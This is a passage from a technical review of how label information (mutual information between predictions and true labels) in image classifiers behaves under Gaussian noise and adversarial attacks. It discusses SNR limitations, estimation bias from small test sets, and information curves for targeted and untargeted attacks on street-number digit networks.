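That result runs against an earlier generalization. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) sums up two studies from 2019 as showing that ordinarily trained networks are most sensitive to everything except low frequencies. The data probably explain the difference, since Bernhard and colleagues found that most of the useful information in SVHN lies at low frequencies, while in CIFAR-10 it is more spread out. Gaussian noise that is independent from pixel to pixel has the same average strength at every frequency. On street numbers, then, a good part of it falls where Bernhard's network hardly reacts, and noise of the same SNR confined to low frequencies would probably give a lower curve. (Their network was a different and larger type than the 2018 one and saw the images in colour, so this is a guess about the 2018 curves.)

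The effect also appears outside convolutional networks. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) first measured the faintest pattern two models could detect at each frequency, by asking them whether they saw one. It then added noise of equal total size in different frequency bands to photographs that the models had to classify. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the bands where the models were best at detecting patterns, even though the SNR would have been exactly the same in every band. The evidence is narrow because both models, InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B, belong to the same family.

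A possible remedy is to compute a separate ratio for each frequency. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan do this in *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness*. They associate robust features with low frequencies and high ratios, and fragile features with high frequencies and low ratios. However, an information curve would then have many horizontal axes instead of one, which would make the plot much less simple.

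The position of the noise also matters, but the SNR doesn't measure it. On a 32-by-32 image, a change of 8/255 at every pixel has almost the same norm as a change of 0.1 at only 100 pixels. Those 100 pixels could lie along the strokes of the digit or in a corner of the wall behind it, and the SNR would be the same. The numerator has the same weakness, because ‖x‖ counts everything in the picture as signal, including the wall and the neighbouring digits. Position can even decide the label, since, as Galloway and colleagues point out, two SVHN images with different labels may differ only by a shift of a few pixels that brings a different digit into the centre.

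For the master's thesis *Signal to Noise Dynamics and Feature Robustness in Convolutional Neural Networks*, completed after October 2024, Fiorentinos used brain scans on which the tumour had already been outlined. She counted a network's activity inside the outline as signal and the activity outside it as noise, and followed their ratio through the layers of nine well-known convolutional networks. At each layer she also trained a simple classifier on the activity to separate the classes. After she added heavy Gaussian noise to the scans, the classifiers were still nearly perfect in the last layers of VGG16 and Xception, though the ratio had fallen. With the same noise, they did badly at every layer of DenseNet121. Fiorentinos concludes that the ratio alone does not reliably predict accuracy.

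Her finding supports measuring performance at each noise level instead of inferring it from the noise level. It provides little evidence about the 2018 axis in particular. Her ratio is 10 log₁₀ of the mean signal divided by the standard deviation of the noise, and she computes it inside the network, whereas the 2018 formula applies to the input and excludes the image's mean. She also compared the nine networks on only one medical data set and tested no adversarial attacks.

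The SNR also doesn't indicate how much a disturbance affects a person's performance. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, had 14 people and 76 neural networks sort the same photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "bicycle". They converted the photographs to greyscale and cut the contrast to 20%, so that even strong noise would not push pixels past black or white. Then they added Gaussian noise confined to one of seven frequency bands and measured how much noise in each band reduced accuracy to 50%. People were sensitive to noise in a band about one octave wide, meaning that its highest frequency is about twice its lowest. The networks' band was two to four times as wide. Noise outside the human band but inside a network's therefore reduces the network's accuracy and has little effect on people's, while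 noise of the same SNR inside the human band can severely reduce both.

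## How accurately can a test set measure label information?

If a confusion matrix is built from 1,000 images, another 1,000 from the same collection would give slightly different counts and a slightly different I(T;Y). Measured accuracy also varies from sample to sample, but it is correct on average. The usual estimate of label information is too high on average, and near the noisy end of a curve the excess can be larger than the true value.

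### Chance irregularities look like dependence

Statisticians call the usual calculation, which treats observed frequencies as true probabilities, the plug-in estimate.

A network that ignores the image and guesses at random among ten equally common digits has zero label information. With 1,000 test images, each of the 100 cells should hold ten images, but by chance one might hold seven and another fourteen. The plug-in estimate is never negative and is zero only when the counts match independence exactly, so any chance deviation makes it too high.

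*Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (Ince, Schultz and Panzeri, 2015) explains the same effect through entropies, for neuroscientists who measure how much nerve cells convey about a stimulus. Sampling makes a distribution look less even than it is, so plug-in entropies are too low. Label information can be written as H(T) − H(T|Y), which equals H(Y) − H(Y|T). The estimate of H(T) uses all 1,000 images, but each row of H(T|Y) uses only about 100. The estimate of H(T|Y) is therefore further below its true value than the estimate of H(T), so the estimate of label information is too high.

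For large samples they give a first-order formula for the bias. In the notation used here it is

bias ≈ [ Σ (R_y − 1) − (R − 1) ] / (2N ln 2) bits

where N is the number of independent test images, R_y is the number of different labels that the network can return for images of class y, R is the number that it can return at all, and the sum runs over the classes. If every cell of a K-by-K table can occur, the bracket is K(K−1) − (K−1), and the formula becomes

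bias ≈ (K−1)² / (2N ln 2) bits

For ten digits and 1,000 images, the average is 81/1,386, or 0.058 bits. By standard statistical theory, about 95% of tests on a network that guesses at random would give less than 0.074 bits, so a single point below that level on a ten-digit curve is compatible with no information.

For the ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes, the formula gives a bias of 14.4 bits. This is impossible, because label information cannot exceed log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits. The formula assumes that every cell that can occur receives many images, but here 50,000 images are spread over a million cells. The real bias is smaller but still very large. If a network guesses at random, the 50 images of one class receive almost 50 different labels, so H(T|Y) appears to be about 5.6 bits when it is really 9.97. The plug-in estimate of label information is then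 about 4.4 bits, although the true value is zero.

### Where on the curve the bias falls

The bias depends on how many cells of the table can be filled. A perfect digit classifier fills only the ten diagonal cells, and for 1,000 images the formula gives a bias of −0.006 bits (slightly negative because the sample understates the label entropy). A classifier whose only mistake is returning the next digit up can fill 20 cells, and its bias is also close to zero. As noise scatters the predictions over the whole table, the bias rises towards 0.058 bits. The bias therefore raises the noisy end of a curve, which should approach zero.

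For a small network, the rise begins early. At 90% accuracy with evenly scattered mistakes, each wrong cell holds only about one image, too few for the first-order formula. A direct calculation gives a bias of about 0.07 bits, slightly more than at chance accuracy. At 99% accuracy, the bias is still about 0.03 bits.

This bias explains most of the gap between the label information measured for the two street-number networks and the minimum that their accuracies allow. Adding the expected bias to those minimums gives about 2.48 and 2.74 bits, close to the measured values of 2.50 and 2.75.

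An error of 0.07 bits hardly matters when the measurement is 2.5 bits, but under heavy noise it could be the whole measurement. Its size there depends on how the network fails. A network that returns only two of the ten labels has a bias of about 0.006 bits, and one that always returns the same label has none. So two disturbances could both destroy all the information and still give curves that end about 0.06 bits apart.

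### The bias in hearing tests

Miller and Nicely's consonant tests had 4,000 responses for each condition and a 16-by-16 table, for which the formula gives a bias of 0.041 bits. They measured 0.061 bits at their highest noise level, so about two thirds of that value is probably bias. The remaining 0.020 bits are close to the 0.021 bits they measured for voicing alone, which has negligible bias because its table is only two by two. Almost all the information listeners received at that noise level was therefore probably about voicing. The 0.001 bits measured for place of articulation are about what chance would produce.

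Hearing researchers often have far less data than this, because a patient can't sit through thousands of syllables. Sagi and Svirsky (2008), in *Information transfer analysis*, examined the resulting upward bias in this kind of test. They suggested that researchers could still use the inflated values to compare conditions if they assume the bias is the same in each.

Leijon, Henter and Dahlquist (2016), in *Bayesian Analysis of Phoneme Confusion Matrices*, showed that this assumption is false. They simulated listeners whose confusion tables varied around Miller and Nicely's, so the true information was known, and gave each listener between 2 and 20 test items per consonant. At −12 decibels the true value was about 1.3 bits. With five items per consonant, the plug-in estimates were typically about 2.2 bits, close to the true value with 6 decibels less noise. The first-order formula would predict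 a bias of 2.0 bits here, more than twice the bias they found. In difficult conditions they considered the estimates for single listeners unreliable even with 20 items per consonant.

The bias was larger in heavier noise, so it hid part of the difference between conditions. Leijon and colleagues simulated groups of 20 listeners, with five items per consonant, and compared a condition at −6 decibels with slightly easier ones. Conventional 95% confidence intervals contained the true improvement in 83% of trials for a 1-decibel difference, 53% for 2 decibels and 26% for 3. An information curve estimated from too few images would likewise tend to look flatter than the true curve.

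Researchers often add all the listeners' tables together before computing the information to get a larger sample, but this creates an error in the opposite direction. In the simulations, it lowered the result by about 0.4 bits at −12 decibels, and neither more listeners nor more items removed the error. This happens because listeners make different mistakes, and adding the tables obscures each listener's pattern. The error may be smaller in real groups, since the simulation deliberately made listeners rather different from one another.

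Adding the tables of several trained networks has the same effect. If one network shifts every digit's label up by one and another shifts it down by one, each network's labels convey 3.32 bits about ten equally common digits. In their combined table, every digit has two equally likely labels, and the information is only 2.32 bits. A tester with five training runs should compute the information for each run and average the results.

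### Corrections and error bars

The simplest remedy is to use more images. With the full SVHN test set of 26,032 images, the first-order bias is 0.002 bits. Adding Gaussian noise takes almost no computing, so there is little reason to measure a noise curve on only 1,000 images. Attacks take much more computing. Ince and colleagues found in one simulation that the bias became negligible once each stimulus had 32 times as many trials as there were possible responses. As a rough guide, that means 320 images of each of the ten digits, or 3,200 in total.

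If the sample has to stay small, a tester can subtract an estimate of the bias. Ince and colleagues describe several methods:

- The Panzeri–Treves correction subtracts the first-order formula. It requires the number of cells that can occur, and counting only the occupied cells gives too few. In the 90% accuracy case above, about a third of the wrong cells would be empty by luck, and the correction would remove only about half of the bias. A Bayesian version estimates how many cells are missing.
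- Quadratic extrapolation recomputes the information on halves and quarters of the data, and fits a curve of the form I + a/N + b/N² to see where the value is heading as N grows. It takes seven calculations in all.
- The Nemenman–Shafee–Bialek method starts from a prior that treats all values of the entropy as equally likely. It does not assume a large sample, but it is harder to program.

All of these methods generally improved on the plug-in estimate in a test on simulated nerve cells, and the third was especially effective. The simulated cells were modelled on recordings from rats whose whiskers were vibrated in 13 ways.

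Leijon and colleagues favour a different Bayesian method, which estimates a range of plausible values for every cell and uses the whole group's results to make each listener's estimates more stable. In the comparisons described above, its 90% intervals contained the true median improvement more than 98% of the time. Because the method moves each listener's estimate towards the group's, it is less suitable for studying how individuals differ.

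Shuffling the labels shows, without any formula, what values to expect when the predictions carry no information about the labels. The tester keeps the network's predictions, randomly reassigns the true labels among the images, and recomputes the information, perhaps 200 times. Any information measured after shuffling is due to chance. If the original value falls within the range of the shuffled values, the test has not detected any information.

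The shuffled average estimates the bias of a classifier that conveys no information, so subtracting it from every point on the curve can overcorrect. For a perfect digit classifier tested on 1,000 images, it would remove 0.058 bits, though the true bias is slightly negative. *Morphological Neural Computation Restores Discrimination of Naturalistic Textures in Trans-radial Amputees*, in which amputees identified six textures, applied the Panzeri–Treves correction and then subtracted the average of 200 "bootstrap repetitions". These were presumably shuffles, since subtracting the average of an ordinary bootstrap would cancel the information itself. Removing the bias twice is cautious and probably gives values that are somewhat low.

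The ordinary bootstrap gives error bars for a point. The tester draws 1,000 images from the original 1,000 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The tester then recomputes the information and repeats the process many times. The spread of the results shows how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. For the 90% classifier with evenly scattered mistakes, the standard error should be about 0.06 bits. The gap of 0.25 bits between the two street-number networks on clean images is therefore unlikely to be due to which images happened to be drawn, but only more training runs could show whether weight decay caused it.

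Bootstrap intervals need care when input noise is high, because resampling adds random variation to that already in the test set, which inflates the estimate further. If the true information is zero and the original estimate is 0.058 bits, the resampled estimates will centre on roughly 0.12 bits. An interval taken directly from them would exclude zero, and often the original estimate too.

### Several versions of one image

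All these calculations assume N independent test images. The all-targets attack's 9,000 images are not independent, because they include nine copies of each of 1,000 images. If the attack is too weak to change any predictions, all nine copies of an image receive the same label. Every count in the table is then nine times what it would be with one copy per image, so the frequencies are unchanged and the bias is still 0.058 bits. Using N = 9,000 in the formula would give 0.006 bits, and error bars based on 9,000 images would be three times too narrow.

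If the attack always succeeds, each image contributes one copy to each of the nine wrong labels. The rows are then even by construction, so chance has almost no effect on them. No single value of N is right for the whole curve. A bootstrap can handle this if the tester resamples original images and keeps the nine copies of each together.

Repeated draws of Gaussian noise work similarly. A tester can add ten different sets of random numbers to each image and put all 10,000 predictions in one table. Pooling them is valid because the network and the noise level stay the same. The ten draws are nearly as good as ten times as many images when heavy noise largely determines the prediction, but they add nothing when the noise is too weak to change it. At noise levels in between, they show how much of the scatter comes from the noise and how much from the choice of images.

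### Why not measure the information inside the network?

Before the network returns a label, each of its layers turns the image into a list of numbers, and researchers have often wanted to know how much information those numbers hold. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) note in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* that mutual information is generally hard to compute, with two notable exceptions: when all the variables are discrete, and when they are all jointly Gaussian. Label information is the first kind of exception, since T and Y can each take only ten values.

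The problem that Cheng and colleagues met in their wider layers is most severe when T is a whole hidden layer. The layer might hold 256 numbers with many decimal places, so no two test images are likely to produce exactly the same list. If none do, the plug-in estimate equals the label entropy, even for a network with random weights.

Grouping the numbers into intervals lowers the estimate, but the result then depends on their width. Paninski (2003) proved that the most common estimation techniques, if misapplied, can give arbitrarily poor results even with unlimited data. For instance, if the number of intervals grows as fast as the number of images, most intervals will still hold only one image.

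The mutual information I(X;T) between the image X and a layer T can also be infinite when both are continuous and the network adds no randomness of its own, as *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) points out, citing earlier work. The paper recommends adding noise or rounding the values to make it finite. Information about the label doesn't have this problem, because it can never exceed H(Y) for any layer.

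*Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019) estimates I(X;T) on the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where T is the network's ten output probabilities. The paper rounds each probability to 7 bits, or 128 levels, because this was the coarsest rounding that caused no classification errors. It calculates a margin of error of ±0.32 bits by taking the result of a formula for one variable with 128 values and multiplying it by ten. That formula requires many more samples than possible values. MNIST has enough images to meet this requirement for each output separately but not for all ten together, so the margin is probably too small for networks whose outputs vary a lot.

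Using the returned label avoids choices of this kind, but it discards whatever else the last layer conveys about Y.

### Using the predicted probabilities

Most classifiers can convert their scores into a probability for each label. The cross-entropy is the average, over the test images, of −log₂ q, where q is the probability that the network gave to the true label. (Software usually reports it with natural logarithms, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits.) Alemi and colleagues derive a lower bound on the information from it. Write Z for the network's full output. Then

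I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy

Kolchinsky and colleagues split the cross-entropy into two parts. The first is H(Y|Z), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the output is known. The second is a nonnegative penalty for the mismatch between the stated probabilities and the true ones. The bound equals the information if and only if this penalty is zero.

For ten equally common digits, a network with 90% accuracy might always give a probability of 0.9 to its chosen digit and 1/90 to each of the others. If its mistakes are evenly scattered, the cross-entropy is 0.79 bits and the bound is 2.54 bits, the same as the label information. Suppose instead that the network is certain and always right on half the images, and on the rest gives its choice a probability of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time. Its accuracy and confusion matrix are unchanged, so its label information is too, but the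 bound rises to 2.64 bits because Z also shows which predictions are more likely to be right.

Overconfidence lowers the bound. If the first network assigned probability 0.9999 to each digit it chose and divided the rest evenly among the others, each mistake would have a loss of 16.5 bits and the bound would fall to about 1.7 bits. If the fixed-target attack then made this network return the next digit up every time, still with 0.9999 confidence, every image would have a loss of 16.5 bits and the bound would be −13.1 bits. The bound would still be true, but it would not show how large the label information is, which in this case is the maximum of 3.32 bits.

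The two quantities suit different users. H(Y) minus cross-entropy scores the network for someone who takes its probabilities at face value, which is closer to the position of an operator with no confusion matrix for the current disturbance. It also needs no table, because each image adds one number to an average. If the label entropy is known, the estimate has no upward bias, even with 1,000 classes. But a few images on which the network is confidently wrong can dominate the average, and a single probability of exactly zero for a true label makes the cross-entropy infinite. Label information is less sensitive to such extremes, and a tester can compute it for any system that returns a label, even one that reveals no probabilities.

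## How do the curves differ between Gaussian noise and adversarial perturbations?

As Gaussian noise gets stronger, label information falls to zero. With a stronger adversarial perturbation, it can fall and then rise again while accuracy stays at zero, and one attack in the 2018 paper brings it back to its upper limit. The curves differ because the attacker uses the label to compute the perturbation, whereas Gaussian noise is independent of the label.

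### Why noise can only lose information

Suppose that a label Y influences an image X, that the image influences a prediction T, and that Y has no other influence on T. The data processing inequality then states that

I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

Processing an image can lose information about the label but can't create any. This holds for every classifier, including one that makes random choices.

Gaussian noise adds a step. Write X̃ for the noisy image. The label influences the clean image, the clean image and the noise together make the noisy image, and the network turns the noisy image into a prediction. Applying the inequality twice gives

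I(T;Y) ≤ I(X̃;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

The middle term sets an upper limit on the information curve. This limit never rises as Gaussian noise gets stronger, because strengthening the noise means adding more of it, which is another processing step. The limit also tends to zero, because the digit's contrast is fixed and enough noise makes a 3 and an 8 look practically the same.

Rotation doesn't depend on the label either, so the same inequality applies. The limit hardly falls, though, because anyone who knows the angle can turn the picture back and recover everything except what left the frame. Most of the information that a network loses on a rotated picture is therefore still there.

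This argument fails for an attack that uses the label. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, draw a causal diagram of an attacked image in which the natural image, the label and the network's parameters all cause the perturbation. Removing the arrow from the parameters gives a diagram of attacks that don't use the network's internals, and removing the arrow from the image instead gives a diagram of a single fixed pattern that fools the network on many images. A diagram for Gaussian noise would have none of the three arrows.

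The arrow from the label Y to the perturbation gives Y a second path to T that bypasses the clean image. The network's only input is still the perturbed image X̃, so I(T;Y) ≤ I(X̃;Y) remains true. But X̃ can now contain more information about the label than the clean image does, and a larger perturbation can increase that information.

### Two classes on a line

A model with one number as input shows both cases. The label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The input is yμ plus normally distributed variation with standard deviation σ, and the classifier returns the input's sign. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) analyses a version with many dimensions.

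The classifier is wrong when the variation carries the input past zero, which happens with probability e = Φ(−μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both labels have the same error rate, so the label information is 1 − h(e), with h the entropy of a yes-or-no question as before. Adding Gaussian noise increases σ and leaves μ unchanged:

| μ/σ | Accuracy | Label information (bits) | Information in the input (bits) |
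|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7% | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 0.11 | 0.16 |

The last column is the upper limit set by the data processing inequality. The classifier stays below it because the sign discards the input's distance from zero, and the label is more certain when the input is far from zero. As σ grows, accuracy approaches 50% and both information columns approach zero.

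An attacker who knows the label can instead push every input towards the other class. With μ/σ = 2 and no added noise, the results are:

| Shift against the label | Accuracy | Label information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 0.84 |
| 0.5μ | 84.1% | 0.37 |
| μ | 50% | 0 |
| 1.5μ | 15.9% | 0.37 |
| 2μ | 2.3% | 0.84 |
| 3μ | 0.003% | 0.9995 |

A shift of μ centres both classes on zero, so they have the same distribution and no classifier could tell them apart. A shift of 2μ swaps the two classes. The classifier is then nearly always wrong, but its label information is the same as before the attack, because swapping the label names doesn't change it.

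With a shift of 3μ, the prediction carries more information than the 0.91 bits in the original input. The extra information must come from the attacker, who knew the true label even of inputs that the variation had moved to the wrong side of zero. An attacker who knew only each input's sign, and pushed the input far enough to reverse it, would flip every prediction but leave the label information at 0.84 bits.

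### Noise can sometimes help

A noise curve can rise even though its limit never does, because a badly adjusted classifier may start far below the limit. Suppose every input is exactly −1 or +1, and the classifier returns "+1" only for values above 1.5. Without noise it always returns "−1", so its label information is zero. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 pushes some of the positive inputs over the threshold, and the label information rises to 0.084 bits. It increases to 0.155 bits at a standard deviation of 1, then falls to 0.088 bits at 2.

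*What Is Stochastic Resonance?* (McDonnell and Abbott, 2009) reviews this effect, which physicists have studied in lasers, electronic circuits and nerve cells. The paper defines stochastic resonance broadly, as any case in which randomness improves signal processing. The effect requires a nonlinear system that is suboptimal in some respect, such as the misplaced threshold here. The curve of performance against noise typically peaks at an intermediate noise level.

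An image classifier is nonlinear, so the curve could rise slightly under Gaussian noise. A large rise at low noise levels seems unlikely, because training places the boundaries between classes where they suit clean images. Galloway and colleagues don't report any rise under Gaussian noise. A small bump in the curve could be a real rise or sampling error, and a tester would need repeated draws of noise, and preferably more images, to tell which.

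### The street-number curve under Gaussian noise

Galloway and colleagues found that their networks tolerated Gaussian noise better than any of the three forms of BIM attack they plotted. With Gaussian noise, label information stays on a long plateau and then falls to zero at very low signal-to-noise ratios. The data processing inequality explains the fall to zero but not the length of the plateau, which depends on the network.

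Other networks have much shorter plateaus. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) tested three networks and five people on greyscale photographs with added uniform random noise. Each photograph belonged to one of 16 equally common categories. When the noise width, a measure of its strength, rose from 0 to 0.1, accuracy fell from 90% to 44% for VGG-16, from 82% to 34% for GoogLeNet, and from 70% to 19% for AlexNet. People's accuracy fell only from 81% to 75%.

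The human results show that the noisy photographs still contained information about the category. By Fano's inequality, 75% accuracy with 16 equally common categories guarantees that people's answers carried at least about 2.2 of the 4 available bits. Those answers came from the noisy images, so the images must hold at least that much. They may well hold more, since people saw each photograph for only a fifth of a second. At this noise level, the networks lost label information mostly because they failed to use what the images still contained.

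Galloway and colleagues write that Gaussian noise is the only one of their four disturbances for which label information reaches zero "along with the test accuracy". But the accuracy can't literally be zero. When label information is zero, a network's predictions are independent of the labels, so its accuracy is Σ p_T(k) p_Y(k), where p_T(k) is how often the network returns digit k and p_Y(k) is how often k is the true label. That sum is zero only if every digit the network returns is missing from the test set. A network that always returns 3 is right on every 3, and one that guesses evenly among ten digits is right 10% of the time. The paper's accuracy curve presumably falls to near chance.

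In the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, AlexNet and GoogLeNet called practically every photograph a bottle at noise widths of 0.6 or more. Their answers then conveyed almost no information, but a network that always answers "bottle" still gets 1/16 of the photographs right, or 6.25%.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) describes a similar but more general tendency. As inputs move further from the training data, a network's output often approaches a constant, which is often close to the best prediction that doesn't depend on the input. This seems to conflict with Geirhos and colleagues' finding that the categories the networks chose most often did not match how common those categories were in the training data. The two findings may still be compatible, since a network can give nearly equal probabilities to all the categories and still return whichever is slightly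 more probable.

Something similar could happen with the street-number networks. Their training gave extra weight to rare digits, so the best constant prediction would give every digit a probability of about 10%. Under heavy noise, the network would then return whichever digit had a slightly higher probability than the others, and the frequency of that digit would determine the accuracy.

### The fixed-target attack

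Under the fixed-target attack, label information falls, then rises to the label entropy of 3.2 bits, even though accuracy has fallen to zero.

A simple calculation reproduces this shape. Take ten equally common digits and a network that makes no mistakes on clean images. Suppose the attack has so far moved a share f of the images of each digit to the next digit up. A prediction of 4 then means that the image was originally a 3 with probability f or a 4 with probability 1 − f. The remaining uncertainty is h(f), so

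I(T;Y) = log₂ 10 − h(f)

When the attack has moved half the images, f = 0.5 and the loss is 1 bit, which leaves 2.32 bits. When it has moved all of them, f = 1 and the loss is zero, so the label information returns to 3.32 bits. At the halfway point, the prediction still rules out eight of the ten digits, whereas in the two-class model it can't rule out either class, so no information is left.

Galloway and colleagues describe the minimum of this curve as the point where the perturbed image starts to resemble the target class more than its original one. In the calculation above, the minimum is simply the point where the network classifies half the images as the target class.

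The measured curves fall slightly lower than the calculation predicts. Label information fell from 2.50 bits to about 2.0 in the network trained with weight decay, and from 2.75 bits to about 2.0 in the other. If every prediction left only two candidate digits, at most 1 bit of information about the digit would be lost, even with unequal digit frequencies, and the minimum could not be below 2.2 bits. Some images must therefore have received a third label. If about 2% of the images received one at random, that would account for the 0.2-bit difference.

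### The untargeted and all-targets attacks

The untargeted attack reduces accuracy to zero but does not specify which wrong label the network should return. In the network trained with weight decay, label information reaches a low point and then rises slowly as the SNR falls below about 20 dB. Galloway and colleagues conclude that, below this level, stronger perturbations systematically add structure to the image.

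With ten equally common digits, a network with zero accuracy can have label information anywhere from 0.15 to 3.32 bits, almost the full range, depending on how predictable its wrong labels are. For example, suppose each digit has its own most common wrong label, which the network returns half the time, and the other predictions are spread evenly over the remaining eight wrong labels. The label information is then 0.82 bits. Galloway and colleagues give the example of a 5 that is classified as a 2 more often than as a 1 or a 7, and suggest that the network's region for 5s lies closer to its region for 2s. A rising curve shows that the wrong labels are becoming more predictable. Added structure in the images is one possible reason, but the network might also return certain wrong labels more often without any change that a person would recognize as part of a digit.

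The all-targets attack produces the lowest curve of the three, because its successes spread each digit evenly over the nine wrong labels. Write a for the share of attacked copies that still receive the true label. For ten equally common digits,

I(T;Y) = log₂ 10 − h(a) − (1 − a) log₂ 9

This is the minimum that Fano's inequality allows at accuracy a. It reaches zero at a = 10%, where all ten labels are predicted equally often for every digit. If the attack then reduces accuracy to zero, the formula gives log₂ 10 − log₂ 9 = log₂(10/9) ≈ 0.15 bits, because a prediction of 4 now rules out 4 as the original digit and leaves nine candidates.

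Galloway and colleagues observed this late rise and reported a final value of about 0.2 bits for every network they attacked. The calculation supports their claim that this value doesn't depend on the network, provided the attack always succeeds. Unequal digit frequencies can't explain the difference between 0.15 and 0.2. If each digit's copies are spread evenly over nine labels, H(T|Y) is exactly log₂ 9 whatever the frequencies, and H(T) is at most log₂ 10, so the value can't exceed 0.152 bits. The reported value may be 0.15 rounded up. Otherwise, some copies must have ended at a wrong label other than the attack's target.

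For ten equally common digits, the main reference points are:

| Disturbance | State | Accuracy | Label information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Prediction independent of the image | 10% | 0 |
| Fixed-target attack | Half the images moved | 50% | 2.32 |
| Fixed-target attack | All images moved | 0% | 3.32 |
| Untargeted attack | No correct answers left | 0% | 0.15 to 3.32 |
| All-targets attack | 90% of copies moved | 10% | 0 |
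| All-targets attack | All copies moved | 0% | 0.15 |

Two of these rows have 10% accuracy and zero bits for different reasons. With heavy noise, the image no longer shows which digit it was. In the all-targets attack, each copy may still look like the original digit, but the attacker has chosen the targets so that the predictions over the whole set carry no information about the original labels.

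The attack curves also differ in position along the SNR axis. Galloway and colleagues found that both targeted attacks needed a stronger perturbation than the untargeted attack for the same drop in performance. That makes sense, since the untargeted attack can use whichever wrong label is easiest to reach. When they warped the images instead of changing pixel values, aiming for the least likely label again took larger changes than aiming for any wrong label.

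### Does full recovery mean that the image has changed class?

Galloway and colleagues interpret the predictions at the end of the fixed-target curve as correct. In their view, the attack has changed a 3 so much that it is now a "legitimate member" of the class of 4s.

Label information depends only on the two labels recorded for each image, so the curve can't show how visible an attack's changes are. If the attack makes the network return the next digit up every time, the confusion matrix is the same whether the attacker redrew every digit or made changes nobody can see.

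Images can also become genuine members of the target class without label information recovering. If an attacker turns every image into a perfect 3, for example, the network always returns 3, so label information is zero. Label information recovers fully only if the attacker gives each digit a different target, so full recovery depends more on that choice than on how the images look.

The 2018 paper's appendix gives separate evidence in a grid of example images, one for each pair of source and target digits. Galloway and colleagues ran BIM on them until the average gap between the network's highest and second-highest probabilities was 91 percentage points. They judge that in almost all cases a person "would likely agree with the target label". They also show a smoothly warped 8 that has become a plausible 6. This supports their reading for these images, but they don't report asking anyone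 else to label them. An attack that stopped as soon as the label changed, rather than continuing to high confidence, would also have altered the images less.

### Perturbations that hold real features

An attacked image can look unchanged to a person and still contain something that predicts the target class. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on the ten classes of photographs in CIFAR-10:

1. They trained an ordinary network.
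2. They gave each training photograph a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule based on its true class.
3. They changed the photograph very slightly so that the network returned the target.
4. They relabelled the photograph with the target class. The result looked mislabelled, such as a dog with the label "cat".
5. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

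The new network reached 63.3% accuracy with random targets and 43.7% with the fixed rule, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. Accuracy was higher on a subset of ImageNet, at 87.9% and 64.4%.

The fixed rule is the harder test, and it is the same kind of attack as the fixed-target attack on street numbers. Suppose the rule sends dogs to "cat". Everything that looks like a dog in the new training set is then labeled "cat", so a network that relied on visible shapes would learn to call normal dogs cats and score close to zero. The trained network scored 43.7%, so it learned something else that the perturbations had added and that also occurs in normal cats.

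Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A non-robust feature is useful, meaning that this number correlates with the true label, but the correlation does not survive the worst perturbation the attacker may make. They argue that networks rely on such features because ordinary training rewards any pattern that improves accuracy.

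This gives the "legitimate member" reading a weaker meaning. An attacked 3 might have gained real features of a 4, meaning features that help identify 4s in ordinary images, while a person still sees a 3. Zhang and colleagues start from what a person sees and reach almost the opposite conclusion to the 2018 paper. They divide the causes of an image into content, which determines the label, and style, which doesn't. They assume that people can't notice the attack, so the content hasn't changed and the true label stays the same. That assumption suits tiny perturbations, but at the low-SNR end of the 2018 curves the perturbation is at least as large as the image.

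### Perturbations that hold nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attack can succeed without adding any features of the target class. He attacked a CIFAR-10 network with perturbations chosen so that ten other networks trained on the same task still returned the original label. The perturbations therefore had to exploit peculiarities of the attacked network. With changes of at most 8/255 per pixel, the attack produced the target label in 98.6% of cases on that network, but in only 0.8% on a newly trained one. A standard attack produced it in 99.6% and 52.1% of cases, respectively.

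An attack that succeeds 98.6% of the time and sends each of ten equally common classes to its own target class yields at least 3.17 of the possible 3.32 bits of label information. The curve would recover almost completely, even though another network assigns almost none of the images to their target class.

Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with targets shifted up by one, as in the 2018 paper. Networks trained on his images classified 2.5% to 2.8% of normal photographs correctly and gave 71% to 76% the shifted label, so they had learned to recognize the original objects under the wrong names.

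He also built a problem that, in his view, has no non-robust features. Every image is entirely black or entirely white apart from faint pixel noise, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. A network that had memorized the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01, which is far too small to turn a black image white on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. In a two-class problem, flipping almost every answer leaves label information almost unchanged.

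Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had meant to claim only that useful non-robust features exist and are at least partly responsible for networks' vulnerability, not that adversarial examples come only from useful features. They think Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between an attack's ability to fool other networks and the presence of real features, since his images neither fooled other networks nor contained real features.

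Two other responses questioned how much the relabelling experiment proves. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that robust features could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the version with random targets. This objection is weaker for the version with a fixed rule, because the original object's robust features point to the wrong answer.

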